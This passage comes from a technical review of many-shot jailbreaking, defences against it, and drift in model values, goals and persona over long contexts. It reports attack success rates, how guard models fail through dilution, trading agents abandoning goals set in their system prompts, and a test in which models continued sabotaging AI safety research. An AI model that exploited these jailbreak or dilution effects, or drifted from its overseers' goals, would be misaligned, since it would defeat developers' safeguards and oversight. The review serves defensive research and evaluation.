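The length of the training prompts may be another reason. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 shots for harmful questions and 65 for insults, and tested on at most 48. Their flat curves therefore cover only lengths the model had seen in training. Testing the same model with several hundred shots would show whether it had stopped learning from harmful demonstrations or had only learned to resist them at the lengths it was trained on.

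### The cost to ordinary learning

The fine-tuned model could still learn from context. In one test, it had to work out, without instructions, the rule matching strings of ones and zeros to strings of "evens" and "odds" from up to 64 examples. It did essentially as well as the original model. On MT-Bench, a conversation test, it averaged 7.73 out of 10 against the original's 7.85, a difference well within the margin of error. It also refused fewer harmless requests that only looked dangerous.

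The main drawback of fine-tuning appeared in long, harmless conversations. Two language models compared the replies and chose the original model's in 52 to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18 to 23%; the rest were ties. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists. When replies were judged one at a time, its replies were just as acceptable as the original model's.

The ones-and-zeros task doesn't conflict with anything the model learned in training. A model could therefore pass it even if it has become worse at following useful examples that contradict its training, such as a company's unusual definition of a familiar term. A task with reversed labels would test for this directly.

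### A refusal at the end of the prompt

Some defences add text to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Anil and colleagues tested two of these on prompts with 205 demonstrations about deception. Adding examples of refusals at the beginning reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%. Adding warnings at the beginning and end reduced it to 2%.

The position of the added text may explain much of this difference. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one fixed example of a refused request at different places in the prompt. Without it, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 63.5% of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it among the attack's demonstrations, and 4.2% with it after the final request. Kossen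 and colleagues likewise found that when a prompt contained conflicting labels, the most recent ones had the most influence.

The defence had little effect on harmless requests. On XSTest, which measures unnecessary refusals, Llama's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, so the model was not just copying the last response in its context. More likely, the example restored a refusal that training already supported, which should take less evidence than creating a new disposition.

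Chen and colleagues explain both the attack and the defence as temporary fine-tuning. Building on the identity by Dherin and colleagues, they describe each harmful demonstration as a small training step and the final refusal as a step in the opposite direction. They tracked the activation at the end of a harmful request as they added up to 16 harmful demonstrations. On a plot of two principal components, the activation moved steadily from the region of harmful requests to the region of harmless ones.

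This theory has two problems. First, their equation averages the steps across shots. If every shot pushed in the same direction, 16 shots would move the activation no further than one, unless the step size also grew. The equation therefore doesn't explain the steady movement they observed. Second, they claim that the final refusal corrects the representation of the harmful request. But attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so text after the request can't change the activations at the request. The refusal must have its effect at later positions, closer to the reply.

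The paper also gives inconsistent shot counts for the 63.5% success rate, with 32 in the main results and 64 in a later test. In that later test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were more resistant, but without the defence their success rates still rose with more shots, reaching 10.7% and 12.1% at 256. With the defence's refusal at the end, the rates stayed at or below 2.5%.

### Length without demonstrations

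More shots also make a prompt longer, and length alone can change how often a model refuses. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks that required simulated tools and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 random tokens containing no demonstrations. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, or about 40% according to the main text. GPT-5's rate stayed high throughout.

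A lower refusal rate did not always mean that a model carried out more harmful tasks. With 200,000 random tokens, Grok 4 Fast also failed at all the harmless tasks. To measure what a model learns from demonstrations, researchers need to compare each prompt with one of the same length that has none, and check that the model can still do ordinary tasks.

Length also affects *guard models*, separate classifiers that developers use to detect unsafe text. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe content they caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points as the context grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, mainly because harmless text diluted the unsafe content. The detection rate fell from 76% to 25% when harmless text filled the context, but only from about 85% to 68% when repeated unsafe content filled it. Similarly, in the earlier formula for attention, the influence of the shots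 depends on their share of the total. Dilution should be weaker in a prompt full of harmful demonstrations, so a guard model may catch such a prompt more easily than a single harmful passage in a long document.

### Models released in 2026

Developers report that recent models resist jailbreaks better. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer series of actions. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Neither result includes a learning curve, so the improvement could come from a higher intercept, a lower exponent or a higher floor.

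According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, gave harmless replies to all single harmful requests about child safety, but behaved appropriately throughout only 86% of conversations on the subject. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, it did so in 99% of conversations. The gap between single requests and conversations doesn't have to come from in-context learning. The conversations had different scoring rules, and one bad reply was enough to fail. If each of ten replies had an independent 98.5% chance of being appropriate, about 86% of conversations would pass.

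A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, more closely resembles the many-shot experiments. The institute gave models the beginning of a record in which they were already sabotaging AI safety research, then checked whether they continued. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.1%. The rate was 0.8% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, 1.7% for Mythos Preview and 13.6% for Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model. Recent models can therefore differ greatly in how readily they continue bad behaviour presented in the context as their own. The institute cautions that all of these models could tell its tests from real use when asked to, so they might behave differently in real use.

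## How values and goals drift over long interactions

*Drift* is a change in a model's expressed values, goals or persona as an interaction grows longer. People write many-shot jailbreaks to change a model's behaviour, but drift can happen without anyone intending it, as context builds up through ordinary discussion, reading and work.

Some changes in a model's opinions and goals are reasonable. For example, a model should stop recommending a drug after reading that the drug has a dangerous side effect. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes between chatbot users who revise a belief in response to new evidence and those who drift by giving way to a chatbot's repeated nudging. The distinction also works for models, since a context may supply a reason to change or only pressure and a pattern to follow.

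Comparing a model's answers before and after a long interaction can't tell these causes apart. More specific comparisons can help:

| Possible cause of the change | Comparison that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|
| New evidence | The same interaction without the relevant facts |
| Imitation of earlier turns | A history of the same length in which the assistant acted differently |
| Agreement with the user | The same facts from a user with the opposite opinion |
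| Role-play | The same words presented as somebody else's |
| Loss of early instructions | Meaningless text of the same length, or the instructions repeated at the end |

### Opinions after debate and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that added text to the context, then asked the question again. They measured *stated belief* by having the model choose between a statement for a position and one against it. They measured *behaviour* by observing what the model did in a related task, often with software tools. For example, they might ask a model whether it supports stricter immigration controls and separately have it act as a border official who must approve or deny entry to a traveller with missing documents. They used GPT-5-mini to judge which position each action reflected.

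Two of the tasks were deliberate attempts to change a model's mind. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides, and in the persuasion task, one model tried to persuade the other for ten rounds. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, chosen because the models disagreed about them. The other two tasks involved no deliberate persuasion. Models either read political books and speeches of up to 80,000 words or researched them on the web, then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Half of the 14 texts leaned conservative and half progressive.

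The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage for behaviour:

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7, 40.6 | 72.7, 43.3 | 13.5, 10.1 | 1.7, 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9, 40.0 | 27.2, 37.8 | 18.4, 17.8 | 10.6, 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0, 25.6 | 9.5, 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2, 23.3 | 10.8, 24.7 |
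| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4, 17.8 | 24.4, 19.4 | 6.7, 15.6 | 5.3, 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4, 23.9 | 37.8, 25.0 | 12.2, 9.1 | 10.1, 8.1 |

The persuasion figures are for a persuader that relied on facts. Other methods were nearly as effective on GPT-5. Even the least effective, appeals to values, changed 60.8% of its stated beliefs.

The smaller figures are hard to interpret because a model can change its answer by chance. Even with nothing in its context, a model that gives the same answer nine times in ten will contradict itself in 18% of repeated pairs. The direction of the changes is more informative, because stated beliefs generally moved towards the politics of the text the model had read, which chance would not explain. But the net movement could be small. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers overall, yet its share of conservative answers rose by only about 7 percentage points after conservative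 texts and fell by about 1 after progressive ones.

Stated beliefs and behaviour did not always change together. Claude's behaviour changed more often than its stated beliefs in debates, while GPT-5's stated beliefs changed more often than its behaviour. For these two models, the choice of persuasion technique significantly affected stated beliefs but had no detectable effect on behaviour. Stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds of persuasion, but behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A developer who only asked a model for its opinions could therefore miss part of the drift.

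Geng and colleagues also varied how much the models read, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With conservative texts, more reading generally produced more change. With progressive texts, any change came early. The models gave mostly progressive answers to begin with, so they had less room to move in that direction.

### Whether the changes were warranted

A high rate of change doesn't by itself show that a model is too easily persuaded. Suppose a Bayesian reasoner gives probability $q$ to the side it currently rejects. It can't expect its own opinion to move in a particular direction, because it would then have moved already. Its average probability for that side after the debate must therefore still be $q$, which limits how often it can change sides:

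$$P(\text{change of side}) \le \frac{q}{0.5} = 2q.$$

A reasoner that is 90% sure of its answers should change sides in at most 20% of debates, however good the arguments are. To change sides 72.7% of the time, as GPT-5 did, a reasoner would have to start by giving the opposing side an average probability of at least 36%. That is plausible for finely balanced dilemmas but not for questions on which the model starts out confident. Researchers could apply this test by recording the model's initial probabilities.

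Geng and colleagues tested whether specific facts caused the changes after reading. They picked out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question, then either removed them or showed the model only those sentences. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90% of its stated beliefs after reading full conservative texts. The rate was the same with the 200 most relevant sentences removed and with only those sentences shown. For DeepSeek V3.1, removing these sentences lowered the rate from about 17% to 7%.

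The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information. Grok's result without the relevant sentences supports this, but its result with only those sentences suggests that they were also enough on their own. Removing sentences also leaves much of a book's argument in place, since authors repeat themselves. So the test doesn't show whether the models were weighing arguments or adopting the outlook of whatever they had just read.

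### Goals in a trading simulation

An agent's goal usually comes from its *system prompt*, the developer's instructions at the start of the context. Goal drift is therefore mostly a conflict between early and late text, and training affects which the model favours. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied goal drift in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals.

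They scored drift against a baseline run in which nothing pushed the agent away from its goal:

$$\text{drift} = \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}},$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% in the baseline to 60% in the test, drift is 0.2. Negative values count as zero.

In one test, agents were told either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and received news and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered them to switch. With a simple system prompt, drift reached 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit agents and 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions agents. The most effective messages appealed to values from training, for example by arguing that higher returns would help pension funds, so some of the drift may be a return to trained dispositions that the prompt had suppressed. Most of the drift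 disappeared when a more forceful system prompt instructed the agents to ignore the other goal completely.

In a harder test, the agent was told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all the stocks it should have. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell stocks than by buying the wrong ones.

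The researchers then tried to separate the effect of distance from that of imitation. When they replaced the profit-seeking period with a single token repeated to the same length, most drift disappeared. The system prompt was just as far away, so distance alone explains little of the drift. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests imitation, but an agent that copies random strings can't use its trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without adopting any other goal. Most correlations between this test's results and the original drift were also not statistically significant.

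*AMEL* (2026) tests for imitation more cleanly, using a different kind of task. A model judges a series of items after a history of verdicts that were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split. The histories differ only in their pattern of verdicts, so the balanced one controls for length. The bias from earlier verdicts did not grow as the history increased from 5 to 50 turns, as would be expected if attention averaged over those verdicts.

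### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Newer models drift much less under this kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with the more forceful prompt and found almost no drift over 30 steps in GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had each model take over for ten more steps from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to it fully.

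The drift score in this study depends on the current portfolio, so a model that takes over GPT-4o mini's portfolio also inherits its score. If 70% of the money is in the wrong stocks, drift is 0.7 before the new model acts. In a related test where the goal changed, many models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. This could reflect imitation or reluctance to undo earlier decisions. Giving a model the same portfolio without GPT-4o mini's messages would help distinguish between the two.

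Ambiguous instructions caused some of the apparent drift. GPT-5-mini did not fully return to its goal when the prompt left out the requirement to reinvest existing holdings, but it consistently did when the prompt included it.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models imitate their own earlier behaviour. After a model had spent 15 steps maximising profits, they changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, with nothing later in the context to announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3 and the standard Claude consistently failed to switch, although Claude usually did when it reasoned first.

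Giving too little weight to the system prompt doesn't fully explain these failures. Gemini usually followed the user when a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, yet it had readily adopted an edited system prompt. Qwen3 followed the system prompt more often in the direct conflict but ignored the edited one. The effect of a drifted history also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room where agents had to put insured patients first, only Qwen3 kept a notable amount of drift after taking over a drifted history under pressure.

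### Away from the assistant persona

A chatbot can also drift from the character that post-training gave it. *The Assistant Axis* measures this drift along a direction in the model's activations, which it computes by subtracting the average activation for many other roles from the average for the default assistant. The researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature.

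Much of this movement may be a reaction to the latest message rather than a build-up over time. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. The history still matters indirectly, because users say different things as a conversation develops. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to end different histories with the same message.

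In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied drift in 57 long sessions donated by developers, most of them software work. They copied a session at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. In a new chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it might choose Python. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. The control was meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure.

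In one session of 1,242 user turns, the average score was 0.72 points lower after the real text than after filler of the same length, so length alone can't explain the drop. Of the 23 models tested on this session, 17 dropped by at least 0.30 points. The drop was often present at the earliest point tested and did not grow steadily. Shuffled text and unrelated real sessions had similar effects, so the drop doesn't depend on the particular history. Something about real working text in general seems to change the model's manner.

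It is unclear whether this counts as a change in values. Ding and colleagues describe it as a change in register, or way of speaking, and do not assume that the model has a lasting self that has changed. A model saying it likes Python is harmless. The drifted contexts improved tool use when the model continued the same task, probably because they contained useful information about it. In ordinary chat, though, the same contexts made models ignore formatting instructions and write much longer replies.

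The drift in emotional conversations can do more harm. In one case, Qwen supported a user's growing belief that they had discovered a new kind of machine mind, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. This looks like agreement with the user as well as a change of persona. Lu and colleagues tested the part played by persona with *activation capping*, which prevents an activation $h$ from falling below a threshold $\tau$ on the assistant axis $v$:

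$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

If $v$ has length 1, $\tau$ is 5 and the activation's reading is 3, the formula adds $2v$ and raises the reading to 5. It leaves readings above 5 unchanged. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and no longer encouraged the delusion. In separate tests of jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four standard benchmarks.

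The model's position on the axis therefore affects its behaviour, but distance from the assistant is not harmful in itself. The *angel* and *demon* roles are about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon role made harmful replies much more likely.

### Broad misalignment from narrow examples

A small amount of text can sometimes change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of that text. In *emergent misalignment*, a model that learns harmful behaviour on one subject behaves harmfully on many. Researchers first observed this after fine-tuning, and in 2025 Nikita Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in the context could also cause it. They attributed it to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context increased the misalignment.

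Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested which features of the context matter. They presented the same eight answers, which gave reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, either as an assistant's replies to earlier questions or as extracts from documents. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions, most of them on other subjects, and counted the replies that a judge model found coherent but clearly misaligned.

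The assistant replies produced 30.0 percentage points more misalignment than the documents for financial advice and 31.6 points more for sports advice. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap remained when the researchers removed every question related to money, physical risk, medicine or crime:

| Context | Financial advice | Sports advice |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers as the assistant's replies | 28.6% | 31.4% |
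| The same answers as documents | 1.1% | 1.4% |

This gap seems to have arisen because the model treated the assistant's replies as a pattern to continue. New evidence can't explain it, because both contexts contained the same advice, and the loss of early instructions can't either, because the contexts were similar in length. When the researchers explicitly asked the model to continue the style of the documents, misalignment rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same request after safe documents of matching length produced no misalignment, so the effect needed both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

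That still leaves imitation, role-play and obedience to an instruction as possible explanations. A test with different message types suggests that the explanation varies by model. When asked to continue the pattern, Gemini did so whether the harmful text came from earlier assistant replies or from the output of a software tool. The source mattered for Grok 4.1, which gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time after financial advice in what appeared to be its own replies, but less than 2% of the time after the same advice from a tool.

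The spread from financial advice to unrelated questions resembles a prototype model, in which a few reckless answers shift a general idea of how the assistant behaves. In many-shot jailbreaking, however, demonstrations about discrimination did not make a model comply with requests about deception. These results don't directly conflict, because the models and measures differed, but similarity between examples and questions is not enough to predict how far a change will spread.

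The number of examples also predicted the size of the effect poorly. In Gemini, the effect of financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts, as the model refused more often. This pattern doesn't fit the belief dynamics model, in which more examples can only strengthen the new response. Several other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, showed no effect. Some smaller open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples.

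### Reminders, new topics and fresh contexts

If models drift because early instructions lose influence, repeating those instructions should help. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi et al., 2025) tested this with three open models that played customers of a shop or an airline. At each turn, it compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and conversation. It measured the difference as a *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Without reminders, the divergence levelled off. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the estimated long-run level for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6, though in some cases the divergence later rose again.

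The researchers estimated this level by fitting a line to the change from each turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t, \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}.$$

They interpret a negative $b$ as a force that pulls the model back towards the equilibrium $D^*$. But random variation around a constant level would give a negative slope too, with $b$ near $-1$, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. The divergence also includes permanent differences between Llama and GPT-4.1. The results therefore show that reminders can help, but are weak evidence for a restoring force, especially because the conversations lasted only about ten turns.

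Ding and colleagues found that a short reminder restored the usual assistant manner in nearly all the models they tested it on. They inserted two user messages, one reminding the model of its identity and one giving an example of the desired format, each with a scripted reply. The effect did not noticeably fade over the periods they tested. Control exchanges suggested that the insertion may reset a model's style in a general way, so the words about identity may not be what causes the effect.

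Liu and colleagues tested whether a system message describing the text as untrusted evidence could prevent misalignment. Without the message, requests to continue the harmful pattern produced misaligned answers 40 to 56% of the time. With it, none of the 105 answers in each of the four conditions were misaligned. The message was there from the start, so the test doesn't show whether it could reverse misalignment that had already appeared.

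Changing the subject has a less consistent effect. Ding and colleagues began each test question by telling the model to set the coding task aside, but the drift persisted. In *The Assistant Axis*, a jailbreak made Qwen play a dealer in inside information, and several ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back towards its usual persona. Qwen had consistently answered earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs. This was a single case study, and the jailbreak text remained in the context throughout.

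Geng and colleagues did not test whether models recover from changes in their political and moral opinions. They asked their questions immediately after each task, so their results don't show how long the changes last. The main trading experiments also add no reminder after an agent has drifted. These experiments show whether a model returns to its goal unaided, with the original instructions still at the top of the context.

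Starting with an empty context removes the influence of the old one, but long-running agents rarely do this. When their context fills up, the software usually replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called *compaction*, and the agent continues from there. In Ding and colleagues' main session, the change in manner persisted through five compactions. Products that save notes about a user between chats could also carry drift into a new conversation.

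## Forecasting the crossover point from short contexts

A developer who knew the crossover point in advance could keep an agent's context below it. Measuring the point directly requires running the model on contexts that long, which takes a lot of compute and is impossible if the point lies beyond the context window. The alternative is to measure the model's behavior on short contexts and extrapolate, but two reasonable curves fitted to the same measurements can give crossover points that differ more than tenfold.

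### The steps of a forecast

1. Choose two responses to compare, preferably ones that begin with different tokens, such as the ordinary label and the rotated one. A written reply needs a stand-in. For harmful requests, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used the probability of the opening words "Here is how".
2. Measure the log-odds at several short lengths, such as 4, 8, 16 and 32 shots, over many contexts with different shots.
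3. Fit a curve that relates the log-odds to the number of shots.
4. Find where the curve reaches zero. This is the predicted $N^*$.
5. Run the model at longer lengths that played no part in the fit, and compare the results with the prediction.

The second step requires choosing whether to average log-odds or probabilities. Suppose the log-odds are -6 in half of the contexts and 2 in the other half. The average log-odds are -2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12, but the average probability is 0.44. The crossover therefore looks distant if we average log-odds and close if we average probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues averaged probabilities.

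### Three growth laws

Let $L$ be the log-odds of the new response after $N$ shots. Three simple curves are

$$L = b + kN, \qquad L = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad L = b + k \ln N.$$

Bayes' rule gives the linear law if every shot is independent evidence of equal strength. The belief dynamics model gives the power of $N$, and the exemplar model's choice rule gives the logarithm. The three laws belong to one family, because the belief dynamics formula is the linear law when $\alpha = 0$ and its shape approaches the logarithm as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

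Take the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $b = -4$, whose true crossover point is 32 shots. The log-odds are -2.26 at 8 shots and -1.36 at 16, a rise of 0.90. Under the linear law, the log-odds keep rising by 0.11 per shot and reach zero at about 28 shots. Under the logarithmic law, they rise by 0.90 per doubling and reach zero at about 46. With $b = -8$, both measurements are 4 lower but the rise is the same, and the forecasts spread much further apart:

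| Log-odds grow with | $N^*$ for $b = -4$ | $N^*$ for $b = -8$ | Log-odds at 32 shots, $b = -8$ | Log-odds at 64 shots, $b = -8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 28 | 64 | -3.6 | 0.0 |
| $N^{0.6}$ | 32 | 102 | -4.0 | -1.9 |
| $\ln N$ | 46 | 1,000 | -4.5 | -3.6 |

The forecasts for $N^*$ in the last column range from 64 to about 1,000 shots, or 3,200 to 50,000 tokens at 50 tokens per shot. The middle row is right only because the calculation assumed the correct $\alpha$. Two measurements can't determine three parameters, so when $\alpha$ is unknown, every $N^*$ in that range fits the measurements equally well.

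Extrapolation also magnifies small measurement errors. If the measured log-odds at 16 shots are 0.2 too high, the logarithmic forecast for $b = -8$ falls from 1,000 shots to about 420. If they are 0.2 too low, it rises to about 4,000. The same errors move the belief dynamics forecast to 79 and 142 shots, respectively.

Another measurement at 32 shots would help, because the laws' predictions then differ by about 0.45 in log-odds. The predicted probabilities are 2.8%, 1.8% and 1.1%, so a researcher who only counted answers would need well over a thousand samples to tell the lower two apart. Reading the token probabilities directly avoids the need for so many samples. At 64 shots the laws are easy to distinguish, but the context is no longer short.

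### Evidence from beyond the crossover point

The laws also differ after override. With two possible answers, the negative log-likelihood of the new one is $\ln(1 + e^{-L})$, which is close to $e^{-L}$ once $L$ is large. The belief dynamics model and the logarithmic law then give

$$e^{-b}\,e^{-\gamma N^{1-\alpha}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{-b}\,N^{-k}.$$

The left expression is a *stretched exponential*, and the right one is a power law. On logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line, while the stretched exponential bends downwards more and more steeply. In the example with $b = -4$, the stretched exponential falls by a factor of about 114 from 128 to 256 shots, and by a factor of about 1,300 over the next doubling. Under the logarithmic law fitted to the same two measurements, the negative log-likelihood falls by a factor of about 2.5 at every doubling.

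Anil and colleagues found power laws in their many-shot experiments, which seems to favour the logarithmic law. Their finding also conflicts with the belief dynamics model in very long contexts. The model's derivation starts from those power laws, but the resulting formula makes the negative log-likelihood of the next answer fall as a stretched exponential.

The persona experiments don't settle this because they stop at 128 shots and the fit compares probabilities, where 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost the same. Negative log-likelihoods from several hundred shots on a task with two answers would be better data, but only where the model is still improving, because a floor on the negative log-likelihood would flatten both curves.

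### Bayesian scaling laws

Arora and colleagues derived a different formula from Bayes' rule and tested it on the later parts of learning curves. They assume that the model considers several tasks that could have produced the examples. Let $\rho^+$ be the prior probability of the true task and $P^+$ the probability that this task gives to each example. Let $\rho^-$ and $P^-$ be the corresponding values for the alternatives. After $n$ shots, the log-odds of the true task are

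$$L_n = \ln\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + Kn\,\ln\frac{P^+}{P^-}.$$

The coefficient $K$ allows a shot to count for more or less than one Bayesian update. These log-odds follow the linear law. The probability of the next example is a weighted average of what the true task and the alternatives predict,

$$\sigma(L_n)\,P^+ + [1 - \sigma(L_n)]\,P^-,$$

where $\sigma$ again turns log-odds into a probability. The probability of the answer therefore can't rise above $P^+$.

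For example, let $\rho^+ = 0.02$, $\rho^- = 0.98$, $P^+ = 0.9$, $P^- = 0.3$ and $K = 0.1$. The true task becomes more likely than the alternatives after about 35 shots, but the answer reaches a probability of 0.5 after about 29, because it also has some probability under the alternatives. If $P^+$ were 0.45, the answer's probability would never reach 0.5, even if the model were certain of the task.

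Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences from five random sources. They fitted four formulas to the first part of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The table gives the prediction error as a share of the average probability, averaged over five model sizes. The bounded power law and the logistic curve both level off at very small and very large numbers of shots:

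| Part of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power law | Logistic | Bounded power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.114 |
| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| First 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian formula predicted best from the least data, but it no longer beat the power law when given the first 10% of the curve. A formula that fits complete curves well can still forecast badly. A version of the Bayesian formula with more free parameters fit complete curves about as well as any formula, with an error of 0.027, but its predictions from the first 5% had the largest error of all, 0.182.

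These forecasts did not involve overriding training, because the five sources were equally common in the training data and the models had no strong disposition against any of them. When Arora and colleagues used further training to suppress some sources, they fitted complete curves instead of predicting the later part of each curve.

They also fitted complete curves for seven language models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. For these models, the abstract's claim that the laws "accurately predict" when suppressed behaviour returns therefore rests on fits made after the full curves had been measured. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error was about 0.02 on three persona tests but 0.19 on harmful requests. Part of that gap may arise because the error is divided by the average probability, which was lower for harmful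 requests.

### Averages that hide individual curves

A power law in the average may not describe any single context. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how this happens when a model makes repeated attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems, the average chance of failure is

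$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is close to a power law.

They found the same pattern in data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. The negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially for each problem or request. For most models, however, the average followed a power law because a few cases had tiny success rates. Llama 3 8B had no such group of hard cases, and its average fell faster than a power law.

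Shots differ from attempts, but the same arithmetic applies. If the log-odds rise linearly in every context but at very different rates, the average negative log-likelihood can still follow a power law. The power laws that Anil and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that log-odds grow logarithmically in any single context.

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes a debate in psychology about the same problem, namely whether individuals learn exponentially while their average looks like a power law. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, shows that a learner who masters situations one at a time has an exponential curve if all situations are equally common, and a power-law curve if their frequencies follow a power law. Averaging can also create a plateau that no individual has. Novikov concludes that one cannot infer a learner's internal structure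 from the shape of its curve.

One remedy is to forecast individual cases first. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated how success rates varied across problems, then used that distribution to calculate the average. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error in the exponent about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the average. For override, a researcher could estimate $N^*$ separately for each context and predict what share of contexts will have crossed over at a given length. The belief dynamics model may be less suited to this, since Bigelow and colleagues report that it fits averages better than raw data.

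### A strong prior or weak evidence

Low log-odds at a short length could mean that the trained disposition is strong, that each shot adds little, or both. Measuring the model with no shots doesn't cleanly isolate the trained disposition, because the first few shots also teach the format and the task. The logarithmic law also doesn't apply to that measurement, because $\ln 0$ is undefined.

The parameters are hard to separate even with complete curves. Arora and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, and concluded that tuning lowers the prior for harmful behaviour without changing the model's knowledge of it. But in their fits for the three persona tests, $K$ also fell by more than half and $P^+$ rose from roughly 0.6 to nearly 1. The strength of a shot depends on $K$, $P^+$ and $P^-$, so the fits don't show that only the prior changed.

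Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether a model's current prediction reveals how it will respond to more evidence. An ideal observer's prediction does not, because one head in two coin tosses and twenty in forty both suggest a probability of 0.5, but the next toss should change the first estimate much more. The researchers gave nine open models either a written record of 64 tosses or just the number of heads and tails, then added sixteen more tosses. They used the size of the change in each model's prediction to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence was equivalent to.

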